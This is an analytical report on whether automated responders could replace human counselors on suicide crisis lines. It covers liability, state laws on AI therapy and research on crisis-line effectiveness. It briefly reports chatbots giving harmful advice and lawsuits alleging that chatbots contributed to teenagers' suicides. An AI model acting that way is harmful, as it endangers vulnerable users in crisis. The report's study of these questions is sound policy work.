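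Responsibility is harder to assign when a center buys its system from a vendor. NEDA and the company that operated its chatbot disagreed about whether their contract covered the change that preceded the harmful advice. Courts can still hold a company accountable, but only after the harm has occurred. The Assembly committee lists more than a dozen cases in which people allege that a chatbot contributed to suicide, self-harm or violence. In one, the family of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who had become dependent on a Character.AI chatbot, settled a wrongful-death lawsuit in January 2026.

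Even with a human on the line, a center may not know where the advice came from. Neville interviewed volunteers at Crisis Text Line and found that some used ChatGPT on their own initiative to proofread messages or look up how to respond to a particular kind of crisis. One volunteer pasted excerpts of real conversations into it. The texters presumably thought a trained person was replying from material the service had approved, and did not know that another company now held part of what they had written. A center that wants to promise human help therefore needs rules for its counselors' private use of AI as well as for its own software.

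Legal responsibility can also make a chatbot less helpful. A company that fears lawsuits has a reason to end any conversation about suicide quickly and display a hotline number. Saltz and Leibowicz compared AI companies' published policies early in 2026. Google's policy for Gemini was to redirect high-risk users to crisis resources without continuing the conversation, while OpenAI described offering empathy and calming exercises along with a referral. They argue that cutting off someone in crisis may itself be harmful, because it can amount to abandoning them.

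Handing people off to a counselor would be a worse problem on a crisis line, because callers have already reached the place where other chatbots send people. A cautious vendor might design an automated responder to transfer every caller who mentions suicide. In SAMHSA's 2020 sample, about 23% of callers had thought about suicide in the past day, so counselors would still need to take about that share of calls, and the callers in most danger would have to wait and explain themselves twice.

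### Deciding whether to send help

988 centers send emergency services on about one call in 50. Before doing so, a counselor has to weigh what the caller has said, what he seems to be leaving out, and the chance that police at the door will frighten him into harming himself. Somebody then has to phone a dispatcher, answer questions and, ideally, keep the caller talking until help comes.

Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that passed self-harm cases from a general-purpose chatbot to the police or connected users directly to human support, although some had staff who reviewed threats of self-harm. They quote an August 2025 statement in which OpenAI said it was not referring such cases to law enforcement, out of respect for users' privacy. This was a policy choice, and an automated responder on a crisis line could instead alert a supervisor, who would read the conversation and decide what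 to do.

The need for rescue is therefore an argument for having a person available on every shift, but not necessarily on every call. This arrangement would work only if the machine recognized which calls needed a person. The supervisor would also join as a stranger at the worst moment and have to persuade someone who had confided in a machine for twenty minutes. Callers agree to about half of the dispatches on imminent-risk calls, and a counselor who has already earned some trust may be more likely to get that agreement.

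Counselors' power to send emergency services also deters people from seeking help. One of LaForge's participants recalled friends warning, when 988 launched, that its counselors would call the police at once. He looked into it and found this was untrue, but he remained afraid. A woman who had texted a crisis line worried that she would end up in the hospital because she had seen stories online of others who had. Crisis Text Line says that fewer than 1% of its conversations lead to a response from emergency services, but centers use active rescue unevenly, so callers can't easily predict what a particular counselor will do. Saltz and Leibowicz add that emergency intervention is especially fraught for minority groups who face a higher risk of police violence.

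LaForge and colleagues found hints that some young adult texters adjusted how suicidal they sounded to get the support they wanted without bringing an ambulance or the police. A counselor who can send emergency responders may therefore hear less of the truth than one who can't.

An automated service with no means of sending emergency responders could promise users that it will never send them, which no 988 counselor can do, and it might reach people who now contact nobody. That is a reasonable argument for a separate, clearly labeled service, but a weak one for removing a crisis line's power to send help. A caller who has taken an overdose and then changed his mind needs an ambulance, and he may lose consciousness before he can call one himself.

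### Callers who stay away

Automating a crisis line could keep some people from contacting it and getting help. Neville cites a 2022 Australian study by Ma and colleagues that surveyed the general public and people who had sought help from Lifeline, Australia's national crisis service. Both groups strongly preferred a real person, and about half of all respondents said they would be less likely to contact the service if they learned it used automation.

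Survey answers are only a rough guide to what people will do in a crisis. The study also appeared before most people had used a modern chatbot, and millions have since discussed their mental health with one. But even a modest loss of callers would weaken the case for full replacement. Suppose again that counselors answer 90 of every 100 contacts, and that an automated responder would answer everyone who still got in touch. If half of callers were wary and a fifth of those stayed away, the line would lose 10 of its 100 contacts. The responder would then talk to 90 people, as many as the counselors did, and would have to help each of them as much as a counselor would to do as much good overall.

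| Callers who stay away | Benefit the responder must give, as a share of a counselor's |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| 5% | about 95% |
| 10% | 100% |
| 25% | 120% |

The table assumes that people who stay away find no help elsewhere, and it leaves out anyone an automated service might attract. That second group could be large, since LaForge and colleagues cite a survey in which only about a quarter of young adults were willing to use a crisis line. If an automated service attracted as many new callers as it lost, the threshold would return to 90%, although the new callers might be in less danger than those who had left. Nobody appears to have measured either number on a working crisis line.

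Offering a choice would avoid some of the loss. A line could tell people at the start that they can talk to an automated system now or wait for a counselor, and those who dislike machines could wait. This works only if callers believe what the line tells them. Neville describes a "transparency dilemma" in which disclosing the use of AI can reduce trust, but concealing it does more damage if people find out. People in acute distress can't be expected to study terms of service, so a line would need to explain the choice in a sentence or two.

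Partial automation could make texters doubt that they are talking to a human even when they are. Texters already complain about replies that seem copied and pasted. If they know that a line automates some conversations, they may take any clumsy message from a tired volunteer as proof that no human is replying. Trans Lifeline, a peer-support line for transgender people, has ruled out partial automation, stating that its support is always led by humans and that machine learning does not shape it.

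Human-staffed lines can lose trust too. In 2022, reporters revealed that Crisis Text Line had provided Loris.ai, a for-profit company it had created, with anonymized conversations between texters and human counselors. Loris.ai used them to develop customer service software. Having human counselors had not prevented the data from being used in a way texters did not expect. Crisis Text Line ended the arrangement after a public outcry.

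### How states have acted on this view

US states have responded in two main ways. Some reserve therapy for licensed professionals. Others allow chatbots to talk with distressed people but require the companies to direct those people to crisis services.

Illinois and Nevada passed the first limits on AI therapy in 2025, and five more states followed in 2026, according to *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026). Most of these laws rely on a state's existing power to license mental health professionals.

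| State | Main restriction | Takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Only licensed professionals may provide therapy, and AI may not make therapeutic decisions independently | 2025 |
| Nevada | Companies may not offer AI programmed to provide professional mental health care | 2025 |
| Vermont | AI may not deliver mental health services independently | June 17, 2026 |
| Tennessee | Nobody may develop or deploy AI that poses as a qualified mental health professional | July 1, 2026 |
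| Maine | AI may not provide therapy, and offering it without a licensed professional is an unfair trade practice | July 29, 2026 |
| Colorado | A licensed person must deliver psychotherapy | August 12, 2026 |
| Rhode Island | Only licensed professionals may conduct therapy, and they may not leave decisions to AI | January 1, 2027 |

The Colorado law also bars companies from marketing a chatbot as equivalent to a licensed therapist or implying that medical confidentiality rules cover what users tell it, according to Colorado Senate Democrats' *Legislation to Establish Guardrails for AI in Healthcare Signed Into Law*. Therapists there may still use AI for administrative work.

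California nearly joined these states. SB 903 would have required a licensed professional to review and approve any therapeutic decision by an AI, and consent before an AI screened someone for psychotherapy, according to CalMatters Digital Democracy's *SB 903* (2026). The bill passed its final votes 74 to 1 in the Assembly and 40 to 0 in the Senate, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 30, 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026).

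California's SB 243, which Governor Newsom approved in October 2025, requires companies that operate companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a hotline or text line. The law defines companion chatbots as AI systems that give humanlike responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over multiple interactions. Companies must also have a protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing content that encourages suicide, and must disclose that it is not human if a reasonable person might think it is. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Oregon's SB 1546 (2026) also requires companies to direct users in crisis to human services.

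Another California law, SB 1119, is named after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Newsom signed it on September 10, 2026. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that a company must alert the parents if its chatbot detects a threat of self-harm by a minor, and that it may be liable if it fails to act. Some parents will learn of a danger in time to help. But teenagers who fear being found out may tell a chatbot less once they know about the rule. One of LaForge's participants texted a crisis line because his parents would have heard a phone call, and another was afraid that his mother or his school would find out he was suicidal.

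AB 1988 would have gone further by pausing the conversation. Didi Hirsch Mental Health Services, a Los Angeles nonprofit that runs a 988 center, sponsored the bill. As introduced in February 2026, it required a chatbot to pause for 20 minutes if a user repeated or escalated a statement of intent to harm themselves or someone else. An April amendment replaced this with a warning after the first such statement and a pause after a second within 72 hours. The pause would last until an employee or agent of the company reviewed the conversation and decided what to do. Throughout, the screen would show how to reach 988.

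The drafters reasoned that an interruption breaks up rumination and gives the user a reason to contact a person. It might do that for some users, but others would find that the only thing they had been willing to talk to had stopped responding after they told the truth twice. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *AB 1988* (2026) records that the board's policy committee recommended supporting the bill, but that staff asked the author's office what training the reviewer would have, what evidence supported the 72-hour window, and whether the bill could set a time limit for the review. The April text had none, so a user could have waited for hours.

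AB 1988 passed the Assembly, but its author had three Senate committee hearings canceled in June 2026 (GovBuddy, *AB 1988*, 2026). The bill appears to have lapsed, because California's two-year session has since ended (WilmerHale, *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation*, 2026).

### Whether these laws reach a crisis line

None of these laws clearly stops a crisis line from replacing its own counselors with an automated responder. The therapy laws protect work that requires a license, and most crisis counseling doesn't require one. Rhode Island's law forbids anyone to provide therapy unless a licensed professional conducts it. If a crisis call counted as therapy, the unlicensed people who now answer such calls would also be breaking the law. A state that funds those counselors is unlikely to read its statute that way, and if their work isn't therapy, the same work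 by a machine presumably isn't either. Nevada's test leads to a similar result because it depends on whether the service would count as professional mental health care if a person provided it.

The findings in AB 1988 describe most crisis hotline contacts, including calls to 988, as brief and nonclinical. They also state that companion chatbots are unsuitable for crisis counseling. A legislature that accepted both findings would need a rule written for crisis lines, because a ban on AI therapy would not cover nonclinical work.

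The law is less clear in Illinois and Vermont. Illinois defines therapy to include services that improve a person's mental health, which could describe a good crisis call. It exempts peer support, but only from people who have experienced mental illness or recovered from addiction, so a volunteer with that history could be exempt where a machine was not. Vermont restricts AI that independently delivers mental health services, a wider term than therapy. Because the restriction applies to AI rather than to unlicensed people in general, a court could apply it to an automated responder without outlawing human volunteers. This would depend largely on whether the state treats a crisis call as a mental health service.

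A crisis line could easily satisfy Tennessee's and Colorado's marketing rules by calling its system an automated responder and not comparing it to a therapist.

The routing laws fit a crisis line even less well. An anonymous caller who talks to an automated responder once has not formed the continuing relationship that SB 243 describes. The Assembly committee also reads that law as applying only to platforms that offer more than one chatbot. A responder that remembered repeat callers might come closer to the definition, and LaForge and colleagues cite research in which 37% to 40% of texters had used a service before. But even if SB 243 applied, its main duty would be to refer suicidal users to a crisis line, which they would already have reached. The law also requires disclosure that the responder is not human, but a crisis line the law did not cover would not be bound by that requirement.

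For centers in the 988 network, the more immediate obstacle to automation is the network's own rules on who may answer a call. Those rules do not bind independent helplines like the one NEDA ran. In most states, such a helpline could probably replace its volunteers with an automated system now without breaking the laws on AI therapy or crisis referral.

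## Do human crisis lines help callers?

How good an automated responder needs to be depends on how much human counselors help, which researchers know only roughly. Callers usually feel better by the end of a conversation, and most of those interviewed say it helped. It is much harder to show that they would have been worse off without it. Much of the US evidence comes from one research group, led by Columbia University epidemiologist Madelyn Gould.

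### Changes during the call and in the weeks after

*An evaluation of crisis hotline outcomes. Part 1* (2007), by Kalafat, Gould and colleagues, covers 1,617 people who phoned eight US crisis centers between March 2003 and July 2004 and whom staff had classed as not suicidal. The researchers assessed callers at the start and end of the call and again within about three weeks. Distress and hopelessness fell during the call, and had fallen further by the follow-up among the 801 callers (49.5%) who took part in it. About a third of those with a referral to mental health services had acted on it. Nearly 12% said they had had suicidal thoughts during the call or since, so either staff had missed some suicidal callers or the thoughts began later.

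*An evaluation of crisis hotline outcomes. Part 2* (2007), by Gould, Kalafat and colleagues, covers 1,085 suicidal callers, whose intent to die, hopelessness and psychological pain all fell during the call. The researchers later interviewed 380 (35.0%) of them again. Hopelessness and pain had continued to fall, but intent to die had not, and 43.2% of these callers reported suicidal thoughts since the call, according to a summary by Gould, Lake and colleagues (2025) in *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline (Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline)*.

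A caller's intent to die at the end of the call predicted later suicidal thoughts and behavior better than anything else the researchers measured. This is some reason to take immediate outcomes seriously as a surrogate for outcomes in the following weeks, but it does not show that lowering a caller's intent during the call lowers the later risk. Callers who were less determined to die at the start of the call would probably have ended it with less intent, and done better afterwards, whatever the counselor said.

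### Why improvement is weak proof

People tend to call a crisis line when they feel worst, and many would feel somewhat better later in any case, an effect statisticians call regression to the mean. For example, a woman whose distress ranges from 4 to 8 on a ten-point scale in an ordinary week, and averages 6, might call when it reaches 8. If a researcher interviews her at a random moment two weeks later, she will score 6 on average, a two-point improvement even if nobody answered her call.

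Distress can drop a long way in two weeks without help, so the follow-up results are weaker evidence that counselors helped than the immediate ones. A large drop within a 20-minute call is harder to explain as recovery without help. Still, some crises pass quickly, and the 2007 studies had no comparison group of similar people who called and reached nobody, so the researchers could not tell how much of the improvement was due to the counselor.

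Comparing callers with people who don't call can instead make a crisis line look harmful. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services*, a 2020 research review by Hoffberg, Stearns-Yoder and Brenner, describes a Hong Kong study that matched users of a telephone helpline for older people against coroners' records. Men who used the helpline died by suicide at a rate of 86.3 per 100,000, compared with 32.6 for older men in general. The rates for women were 42.8 and 16.7. It is far more likely that people in greater danger are more inclined to use a helpline than that the helpline more than doubled their risk of suicide.

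Randomly assigning callers to a counselor or to no help would be the clearest test of whether crisis lines help callers, but turning suicidal callers away for research would be hard to justify.

### The callers nobody reached

In the 2007 study, 43.2% of the 380 suicidal callers who took part in the follow-up, or about 164 people, had had suicidal thoughts since the call. It is unknown how many of the other 705 suicidal callers did. The share among all 1,085 could therefore be anywhere from 15% (164 ÷ 1,085), if none of the 705 had suicidal thoughts again, to 80% ((164 + 705) ÷ 1,085), if all of them did.

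| Missing callers who had suicidal thoughts again | Share among all 1,085 callers |
|---|---|
| None | 15% |
| 25% | 31% |
| 43%, the same as those interviewed | 43% |
| 75% | 64% |
| All | 80% |

The two extremes are implausible, but the data cannot show which value between them is right. The usual margin of error for a sample of 380 is about five percentage points either way, and it accounts only for chance. Interviewing ten times as many callers would shrink that margin, but if two-thirds still refused or could not be reached, the range from missing callers would stay 65 points wide. With a range that wide, a study could easily miss a difference between a counselor and an automated responder.

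The missing callers could have moved the result in either direction. Some may have been in the hospital or too depressed to answer the phone, while others may have recovered and not wanted to talk about the crisis again. Callers who took part in the follow-up probably did differ from those who didn't. In the companion study of nonsuicidal callers, participants had been more overwhelmed and had received more referrals than nonparticipants, according to Hoffberg and colleagues. They also describe a Quebec study of 1,206 calls in which the follow-up results covered only 8.7% of the original sample.

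### Surveys after chats and texts

Chat and text services can send everyone a survey as soon as the conversation ends, which is much cheaper than phoning people weeks later. Gould, Chowdhury and colleagues used this method in 2021 to study the Lifeline's chat service, with 13,130 pairs of surveys that users filled in before and after a chat. Almost 84% of these users reported current or recent suicidal thoughts. On average, users were less distressed after the chat. Among the suicidal users, two-thirds said the chat had helped and 45% said they felt less suicidal.

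*Crisis text-line interventions* (Gould, Pisani and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar study of Crisis Text Line conversations from October 2017 to October 2018. Nearly 90% of suicidal texters who answered the survey said the conversation had helped, and nearly half said they were less suicidal. Crisis Text Line paid for part of the study, and one of the researchers worked there.

Of 380,850 eligible texters, 85,877 (22.5%) answered at least the survey's first question, which asked whether the conversation was helpful. The service did not send the survey to texters for whom it had called emergency services. It also left out conversations of fewer than ten messages, reasoning that these people had probably not engaged with the service. This is a reasonable way to exclude accidental contacts, but it also excludes anyone who gave up after three messages because the replies were slow or unhelpful.

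In the survey, 55,959 texters agreed that their counselor was genuinely concerned for their well-being, which is 84% of those who answered the question, 65% of those who started the survey, and 15% of all eligible texters. The researchers tried to correct for nonresponse by reweighting the sample with 237 variables, including the time of day, the number of messages and the words people used. The reweighted sample looked much like the original, which is reassuring about the kinds of people who responded. But the researchers could not observe whether the conversation had helped the people who ignored the survey, and texters who found the conversation useless may have been less likely to respond.

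Results from a Quebec chat service suggest that the measured benefit depends heavily on whether counselors or users are asked. In *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Suicide.ca, Quebec's Digital Suicide Prevention Strategy Platform*, Côté and Lane (2024) report that counselors thought the user felt better after 56% of 4,573 contacts and were unsure about another 34%. Among the 259 suicidal users who completed a survey, 83% said they felt better, calmer or more relaxed. Counselors may find it hard to judge a person's mood from text, but satisfied users may also have been more willing to complete the survey.

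### Interviews with 437 suicidal callers

The most detailed recent evidence on phone calls comes from interviews that Gould and colleagues published in 2025. They chose 12 Lifeline centers to represent the network by region and size, and recruited suicidal adults who called between April 2020 and August 2021. Interviewers who did not work for the centers phoned the callers an average of 13 days after the call. SAMHSA funded the study through Vibrant Emotional Health, where one of the researchers worked.

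These callers were often in serious danger. Just over half had attempted suicide, and a similar share said that when they called they had been at least somewhat likely to act on their suicidal thoughts. In total, 97.7% said the call had helped, 71.7% a lot and 26.0% a little. Seven people said it had neither helped nor hurt, and three said it had made things a little worse. When asked how much the call had stopped them from killing themselves, 69.6% said a lot and 18.5% a little, which the researchers combine as 88.1%. However, 40.8% had had suicidal thoughts since the call.

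These results are compatible because a call can get someone safely through the night without ending the thoughts that led to it, and a good safety plan allows for those thoughts to return. But the 88.1% is based on callers' judgments of what they would have done if they had not called. They cannot know this, so the figure is not a reliable measure of the share of callers whose lives the counselors saved.

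The other answers suggest that some callers interpreted the question loosely. In the same interviews, 111 people said they had been not at all likely to act on their suicidal thoughts when they called. Only 44 people said the question about being stopped did not apply because they had not been at risk, and seven said the call had not stopped them at all. Allowing for three missing answers, at least 57 of the 111 still said that the call had stopped them from killing themselves. They may have meant that it helped them turn away from the idea, or wanted to say something kind about the counselor.

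Ratings of helpfulness were also a poor guide to how callers were doing two weeks later. Thoughts of suicide returned for 51.6% of callers who had been extremely likely to act on them and 27.9% of those who had been not at all likely, yet callers who had been more likely to act found the call just as helpful as others did. However, callers who rated their counselor's conduct highly reported fewer recurring thoughts. So few people gave the call a poor rating that the researchers could not analyze what had gone wrong for them. A measure on which 98% of callers answer favorably can hardly show that one service is better than another.

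The study lost potential participants at several points.

| Stage | Callers remaining | Why the others dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Counselor asked for permission at the end of the call | 1,169 | |
| Agreed to be contacted | 900 | 269 did not agree |
| Selected for an interview | 642 | 258 not selected, at random within each center |
| Eligible | 620 | 22 ineligible, 14 of whom denied having been suicidal |
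| Interviewed | 437 | 141 not reached, 42 declined |

About 77% of the callers whom counselors approached agreed to be contacted, and about 70% of the eligible people selected completed an interview, so the effective response rate was 0.77 × 0.705, or about 54%. This rate counts the losses that could bias the result, which are the callers who refused permission and those who later declined or did not answer. The final sample is smaller, at 37% of the callers approached, but it leaves out 258 people who were dropped at random and who on average resemble those who remain. By the same reasoning as for the 2007 study, the share of approached callers who had suicidal thoughts again could lie anywhere from 22% to 68%. That range is still wide, but it is 46 points instead of 65.

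It also leaves out everyone whom counselors never approached, including callers who needed emergency services and those who hung up before the end. Emergency services are dispatched on about 2% of 988 calls, and about 23% of callers have had recent suicidal thoughts. If nearly all dispatches involve these callers, rescue cases could make up as many as 9% of suicidal callers. Counselors also had some freedom in choosing whom to approach, and may have been less inclined to ask callers to talk to a researcher when they knew the call had gone badly. The results therefore provide little evidence about the calls on which a mistake would be most dangerous.

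The different methods also make it hard to compare one service with another.

| Service | How researchers asked | Who answered | Said it helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifeline calls | Interview about two weeks later | 437 suicidal adults | 98% |
| Crisis Text Line | Automated survey after the conversation | Suicidal texters, among 85,877 respondents | nearly 90% |
| Veterans Crisis Line | Interview | 155 users referred to a suicide prevention team | nearly 82% |
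| Lifeline chat | Automated survey after the chat | Suicidal users, among 13,130 respondents | 67% |

The difference between the two services in this table may reflect how they were surveyed and whom they reach, rather than whether talking works better than typing. The Lifeline's callers spoke to an interviewer with experience as a crisis counselor, and they may have been more reluctant to give a negative answer than people filling out an online form. They could also say that the call had helped "a little," while Crisis Text Line offered only yes or no. An automated responder that scored 85% on its vendor's own survey would therefore rank above one human service and below the other, but neither comparison would be good evidence of which helps people more.

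### What the reviews say about this research

Hoffberg and colleagues searched for studies published between 1990 and May 2018 and found 33 of whether crisis lines were effective. They judged 80% to be at high risk of bias, meaning that flaws in how researchers chose participants, measured outcomes or handled dropouts could easily have distorted the results. Many studies excluded the callers at highest risk. About half measured outcomes only during or at the end of the contact, and none examined a text service. The reviewers concluded that high-quality evidence of effectiveness was lacking, although they thought the overall results supported keeping and expanding crisis lines.

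Only two of the 33 studies were randomized trials, and neither compared a call with no call. One assigned centers to train their counselors in suicide intervention either earlier or later, and found that callers who spoke to trained counselors ended their calls less suicidal than callers who spoke to counselors not yet trained. This is stronger evidence than a before-and-after change because both groups called at their worst moment, so any natural improvement should have affected both. The trial indicates that what a counselor does affects callers, but it doesn't measure the full benefit of reaching a counselor. The other trial compared programs for the relatives and friends of suicidal men, and had serious problems with dropouts and reporting.

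The reviewers rated only one study, the Hong Kong study of deaths, at low risk of bias. It had a sound method for tracing suicides but was not designed to show whether the helpline prevented them. Researchers can use records to track callers who do not answer follow-up calls. In another study in the review, researchers linked Veterans Crisis Line referrals to medical files. Among callers who had not recently used the veterans' health system, 71% came in for care within a week of the referral. This outcome is useful because it does not depend on anyone's memory or gratitude, but without a comparison group it cannot show how many would have come anyway.

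*Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* (Spahn, Spangenberg and colleagues, 2026) covers 24 studies of adults published between 2005 and September 2025, 16 of them on crisis lines or related online services. Spahn and colleagues found consistent short-term reductions in distress and suicidal thoughts, and described the evidence for phone and text services as "robust." That description is too generous, because they did not formally assess the quality of the studies and they acknowledge that most were observational and so can't establish cause and effect. The consistency of the findings doesn't resolve this problem, since studies that share a weakness can all be wrong in the same direction.

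The two reviews also describe the same Dutch study of 526 crisis chats quite differently. Spahn and colleagues call its results positive overall and comparable to those of phone lines. Hoffberg and colleagues report that raters could judge the change in a user's ambivalence about suicide in only 189 of the chats. Ambivalence improved in 18, worsened in 15 and did not change in 156. About 20% of users seemed to feel better by the end, and 33% did not.

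The newer review includes one exception to the favorable survey results, a moderated Dutch online forum where suicidal people supported one another without counselors. Of 106 users who completed a survey, 35% felt better after using the forum, 53% felt no different and 12% felt worse. This is weak evidence that trained counselors account for the better results elsewhere, because forum users may have differed from people who contacted counselors. But it does show that some users will report feeling worse when a survey asks.

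### Suicide deaths after the launch of 988

Counting deaths across the whole population avoids many of these problems, because death certificates include people who never answer a survey. In April 2026 *JAMA* published a research letter by Patel, Liu and Jena on suicides among people aged 15 to 34 after 988 replaced the ten-digit number. Their data covered January 1999 to December 2024, according to AJMC's *988 Lifeline Launch Linked to 11% Drop in Youth Suicide Deaths* (2026). They fitted a time-series model to the years before the launch, used it to project the trend and seasonal pattern forward, and compared the projection with the deaths that occurred.

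For July 2022 through December 2024, the model projected 39,901 suicides in this age group. The actual number was 35,529, which is 4,372 (11.0%) fewer. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction was 8.7% to 13.1%.

The researchers checked for other explanations. Deaths from cancer, which a crisis line should not affect, did not change significantly. Suicides among young people did not fall similarly in England, which had no comparable change to its crisis lines. The US result also held when the researchers excluded the pandemic years from the data used for the projection. These checks make it less likely that the result came from an error in the death records, a fall in suicides across many countries, or the pandemic.

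The estimate still depends on what would have happened without 988. Among people aged 15 to 34, the suicide rate rose from about 11 per 100,000 in 2010 to nearly 18 in 2022, then fell to about 15, according to Harvard Gazette's *Simpler is better when it comes to saving lives* (2026). If the rise was already ending in 2022, a model that continued it would project too many deaths and so overestimate how many 988 prevented. *Emergency Department Visits for Suspected Suicide Attempts* provides some evidence of an earlier turn, citing research that found that suicide attempts among adolescents fell between 2021 and 2022, particularly among girls. However, attempts and deaths do not always move together, and most people in the *JAMA* study were adults.

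The choice of age group is another reason for caution. Patel told the Harvard Gazette that the possible effect of 988 seemed slight when the researchers first looked at all ages together, and that the large decline appeared when they separated the groups. Younger people use the line more, which was a good reason to look at them. But researchers who examine several groups are more likely to find a large change in one of them by chance, so it matters whether they chose the group beforehand.

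Among people aged 65 and over, who use 988 less, suicides were 4.5% below the projection. The Gazette presents this as further good news, while AJMC treats it as a check on the main result, because the decline was smaller in a group that used the line less. It could also mean that something other than 988 was reducing suicides at all ages. If other causes produced the entire 4.5% decline and affected young people equally, 988 would account for a decline of about 6.5% among young people, or 2,600 fewer deaths instead of 4,372.

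The researchers also compared states. In the ten where answered calls had grown most, monthly calls rose by 146% and youth suicides were 18.2% below the projection. In the ten with the least growth, calls rose by 24% and suicides were 10.6% below. Suicides were further below the projection where calls grew more, as in a dose-response relationship, but a straight line through the two groups implies that they would have been about 9% below even in a state where calls had not grown.

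The remaining states do not fit the pattern well either. The national reduction of 11.0% is barely larger than the 10.6% in the low-growth states. The high-growth states, which include New York and Virginia, have about a sixth of the US population, so their 18.2% reduction should have raised the national figure by more than that. If the figures are consistent, the states in the middle had a slightly smaller reduction than the low-growth states, even though their calls grew faster. The state and national projections were calculated separately and may not add up exactly, but this casts doubt on the idea that deaths fell more where calls grew more.

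Michiko Ueda-Ballmer, a mental health policy researcher who was not involved in the study, told Scientific American that states with higher uptake may also have invested more in suicide prevention generally (*Young adult suicide rates dropped after U.S. launched 988 hotline*). Another outside expert, Jill Harkavy-Friedman of the American Foundation for Suicide Prevention, called the results "very heartening" but wanted to see other studies replicate them (Shastri, 2026, *988 hotline linked to thousands fewer youth suicide deaths since launch*).

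The study makes it more plausible that 988 has saved lives, though probably fewer than 4,372. It evaluates the expansion as a whole, so it can't separate the effects of components such as the shorter number, the publicity, more than $1.5 billion in funding and the extra counselors. It also doesn't compare having a crisis line with having none, because human counselors had been answering the old number since 2005. An automated service could keep the short number and answer quickly, so it might keep some of the benefit, but nobody knows how much of that benefit came from the conversations themselves.

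Even if 988 prevented all 4,372 deaths, it prevented about 1,750 a year, or roughly one for every 3,700 contacts at the 2024 volume. A replacement could prevent none of these deaths and almost everyone who used it could still say the conversation had helped.

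## What listening in on live calls found about quality

Surveys and death records show little about what counselors say to callers, so researchers have listened to live calls. They heard many good conversations, but also basic omissions and a few replies that could have led to a death.

### How silent monitoring works

*RAND's Silent Monitoring Protocol for Assessing Suicide Crisis Line Call Content*, by Jaycox, Ramchand and colleagues, includes the full form that raters from RAND, a US research organization, used at crisis lines in California. The raters spent two to four days at each center and listened during different shifts, so that their assessment of a center would not depend on one quiet afternoon or one unusually skilled counselor.

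Raters first had to decide whether to listen to a call. The form excludes callers who ask not to be monitored, are under 18, do not speak English, or are too intoxicated, psychotic or confused to consent. It also excludes calls to counselors who are not part of the study.

The rater then noted what the call was about and whether suicide came up. For each question about suicide, the rater recorded separately what the counselor asked and what the caller volunteered, and counted a topic as explored only if the counselor asked at least one follow-up question. The rater scored the counselor's manner from 0 (not at all) to 3 (a lot) on items such as reflecting back the caller's feelings, being judgmental, and behaving inappropriately (the form's examples are falling asleep and laughing at the caller). The rater also scored the caller's distress at the start and end of the call and gave overall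 ratings. A counselor got the top rating for collaborative problem-solving by consistently offering choices and asking for the caller's input, and the bottom rating by, for example, suggesting a plan without the caller's input.

If a caller was at imminent risk and the counselor had not resolved it by the end of the call, the rater could alert a supervisor. The form has boxes for the result, including that the alert prompted a rescue, that the center was unable to send one, or that the center does not send help without the caller's consent. Any ethical study would have to allow such alerts, but they mean that researchers may change the outcomes they are trying to observe on the most dangerous calls.

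Listening in unless a caller objects is ethically difficult because callers may be too distressed to take in that they can refuse. Asking everyone for explicit consent would be more respectful, but it would delay help and might lead some callers to hang up. RAND's ethics committee approved the monitoring with the exclusions above. These protect the people least able to consent, but they also remove from the sample teenagers and callers who are drunk or psychotic, with whom a counselor's skill is likely to matter most.

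To check agreement, two raters independently scored the same 18 calls. Jaycox and colleagues report an intraclass correlation for most of the scaled items. This measure is near 1 when scores differ almost entirely because the calls differ, and near 0 when they differ because of the raters or chance.

| What the raters scored | Intraclass correlation |
|---|---|
| Caller's distress at the start | 0.92 |
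| Caller's distress at the end | 0.79 |
| Counselor connected with the caller | 0.60 |
| Counselor showed empathy | 0.56 |
| Overall rapport | 0.49 |
| Overall collaborative problem-solving | 0.46 |
| Counselor was respectful | 0.37 |
| Counselor let the caller talk about feelings | 0.00 |

The zero for letting callers talk may only mean that nearly every counselor did so, leaving raters few differences to detect. The figure for rapport is more worrying, because the raters had three options and chose the same one on only half of the calls. They did better on matters of fact, agreeing 80% of the time on whether the caller was currently thinking about suicide and 94% on past attempts. Even those figures slightly overstate the form's reliability, because some agreement happens by chance. If two raters each independently ticked "no" on 90% of calls, they would agree 82% of the time by chance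 (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

Random disagreement between raters widens the spread of scores, which makes any real gap between a counselor and an automated responder look smaller when measured in standard deviations. With a reliability of 0.49, a true gap of 0.5 standard deviations would appear as about 0.35 (0.5 × √0.49). In a non-inferiority trial with a margin set in standard deviations, unreliable rating could help a worse responder pass.

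### The audit of 14 centers

The largest study of this kind is *Comparing Models of Helper Behavior to Actual Practice in Telephone Crisis Intervention* (Mishara, Chagnon and colleagues, 2007). The researchers monitored 2,611 calls to 14 centers in the 1-800-SUICIDE network, a national line that preceded 988. They could rate 1,431 of the calls; the rest were requests for information, too short, or otherwise impossible to evaluate.

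*Establishing Standards for the Assessment of Suicide Risk Among Callers* (Joiner, Kalafat and colleagues, 2007) reports that counselors did not ask 723 of the 1,431 callers (51%) about suicide. Suicidal thoughts came up with 474 callers, and on 46% of those calls the counselor did not ask about the means the caller might use. (Jaycox and colleagues, summarizing the same audit, say the counselor did not ask about a plan.) Counselors knew that 159 callers were considering suicide and had settled on a method, but asked only 30 of them (19%) whether an attempt was already under way. They asked only 104 callers in the whole study about earlier attempts.

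These omissions broke the accreditation guidelines of the American Association of Suicidology and the procedures set by the centers' own directors. Joiner and colleagues add that researchers had found similar failures among mental health professionals and family doctors.

The companion study of callers whom staff had classed as nonsuicidal gives counselors a reason to raise suicide even with someone calling about a lost job. Of the 801 callers who took part in the follow-up, 52 said they had been having suicidal thoughts when they called, and 27 of those 52 said they had told the counselor. They may have misremembered the calls weeks later, but at least some had probably told the counselor and got no assessment of their risk.

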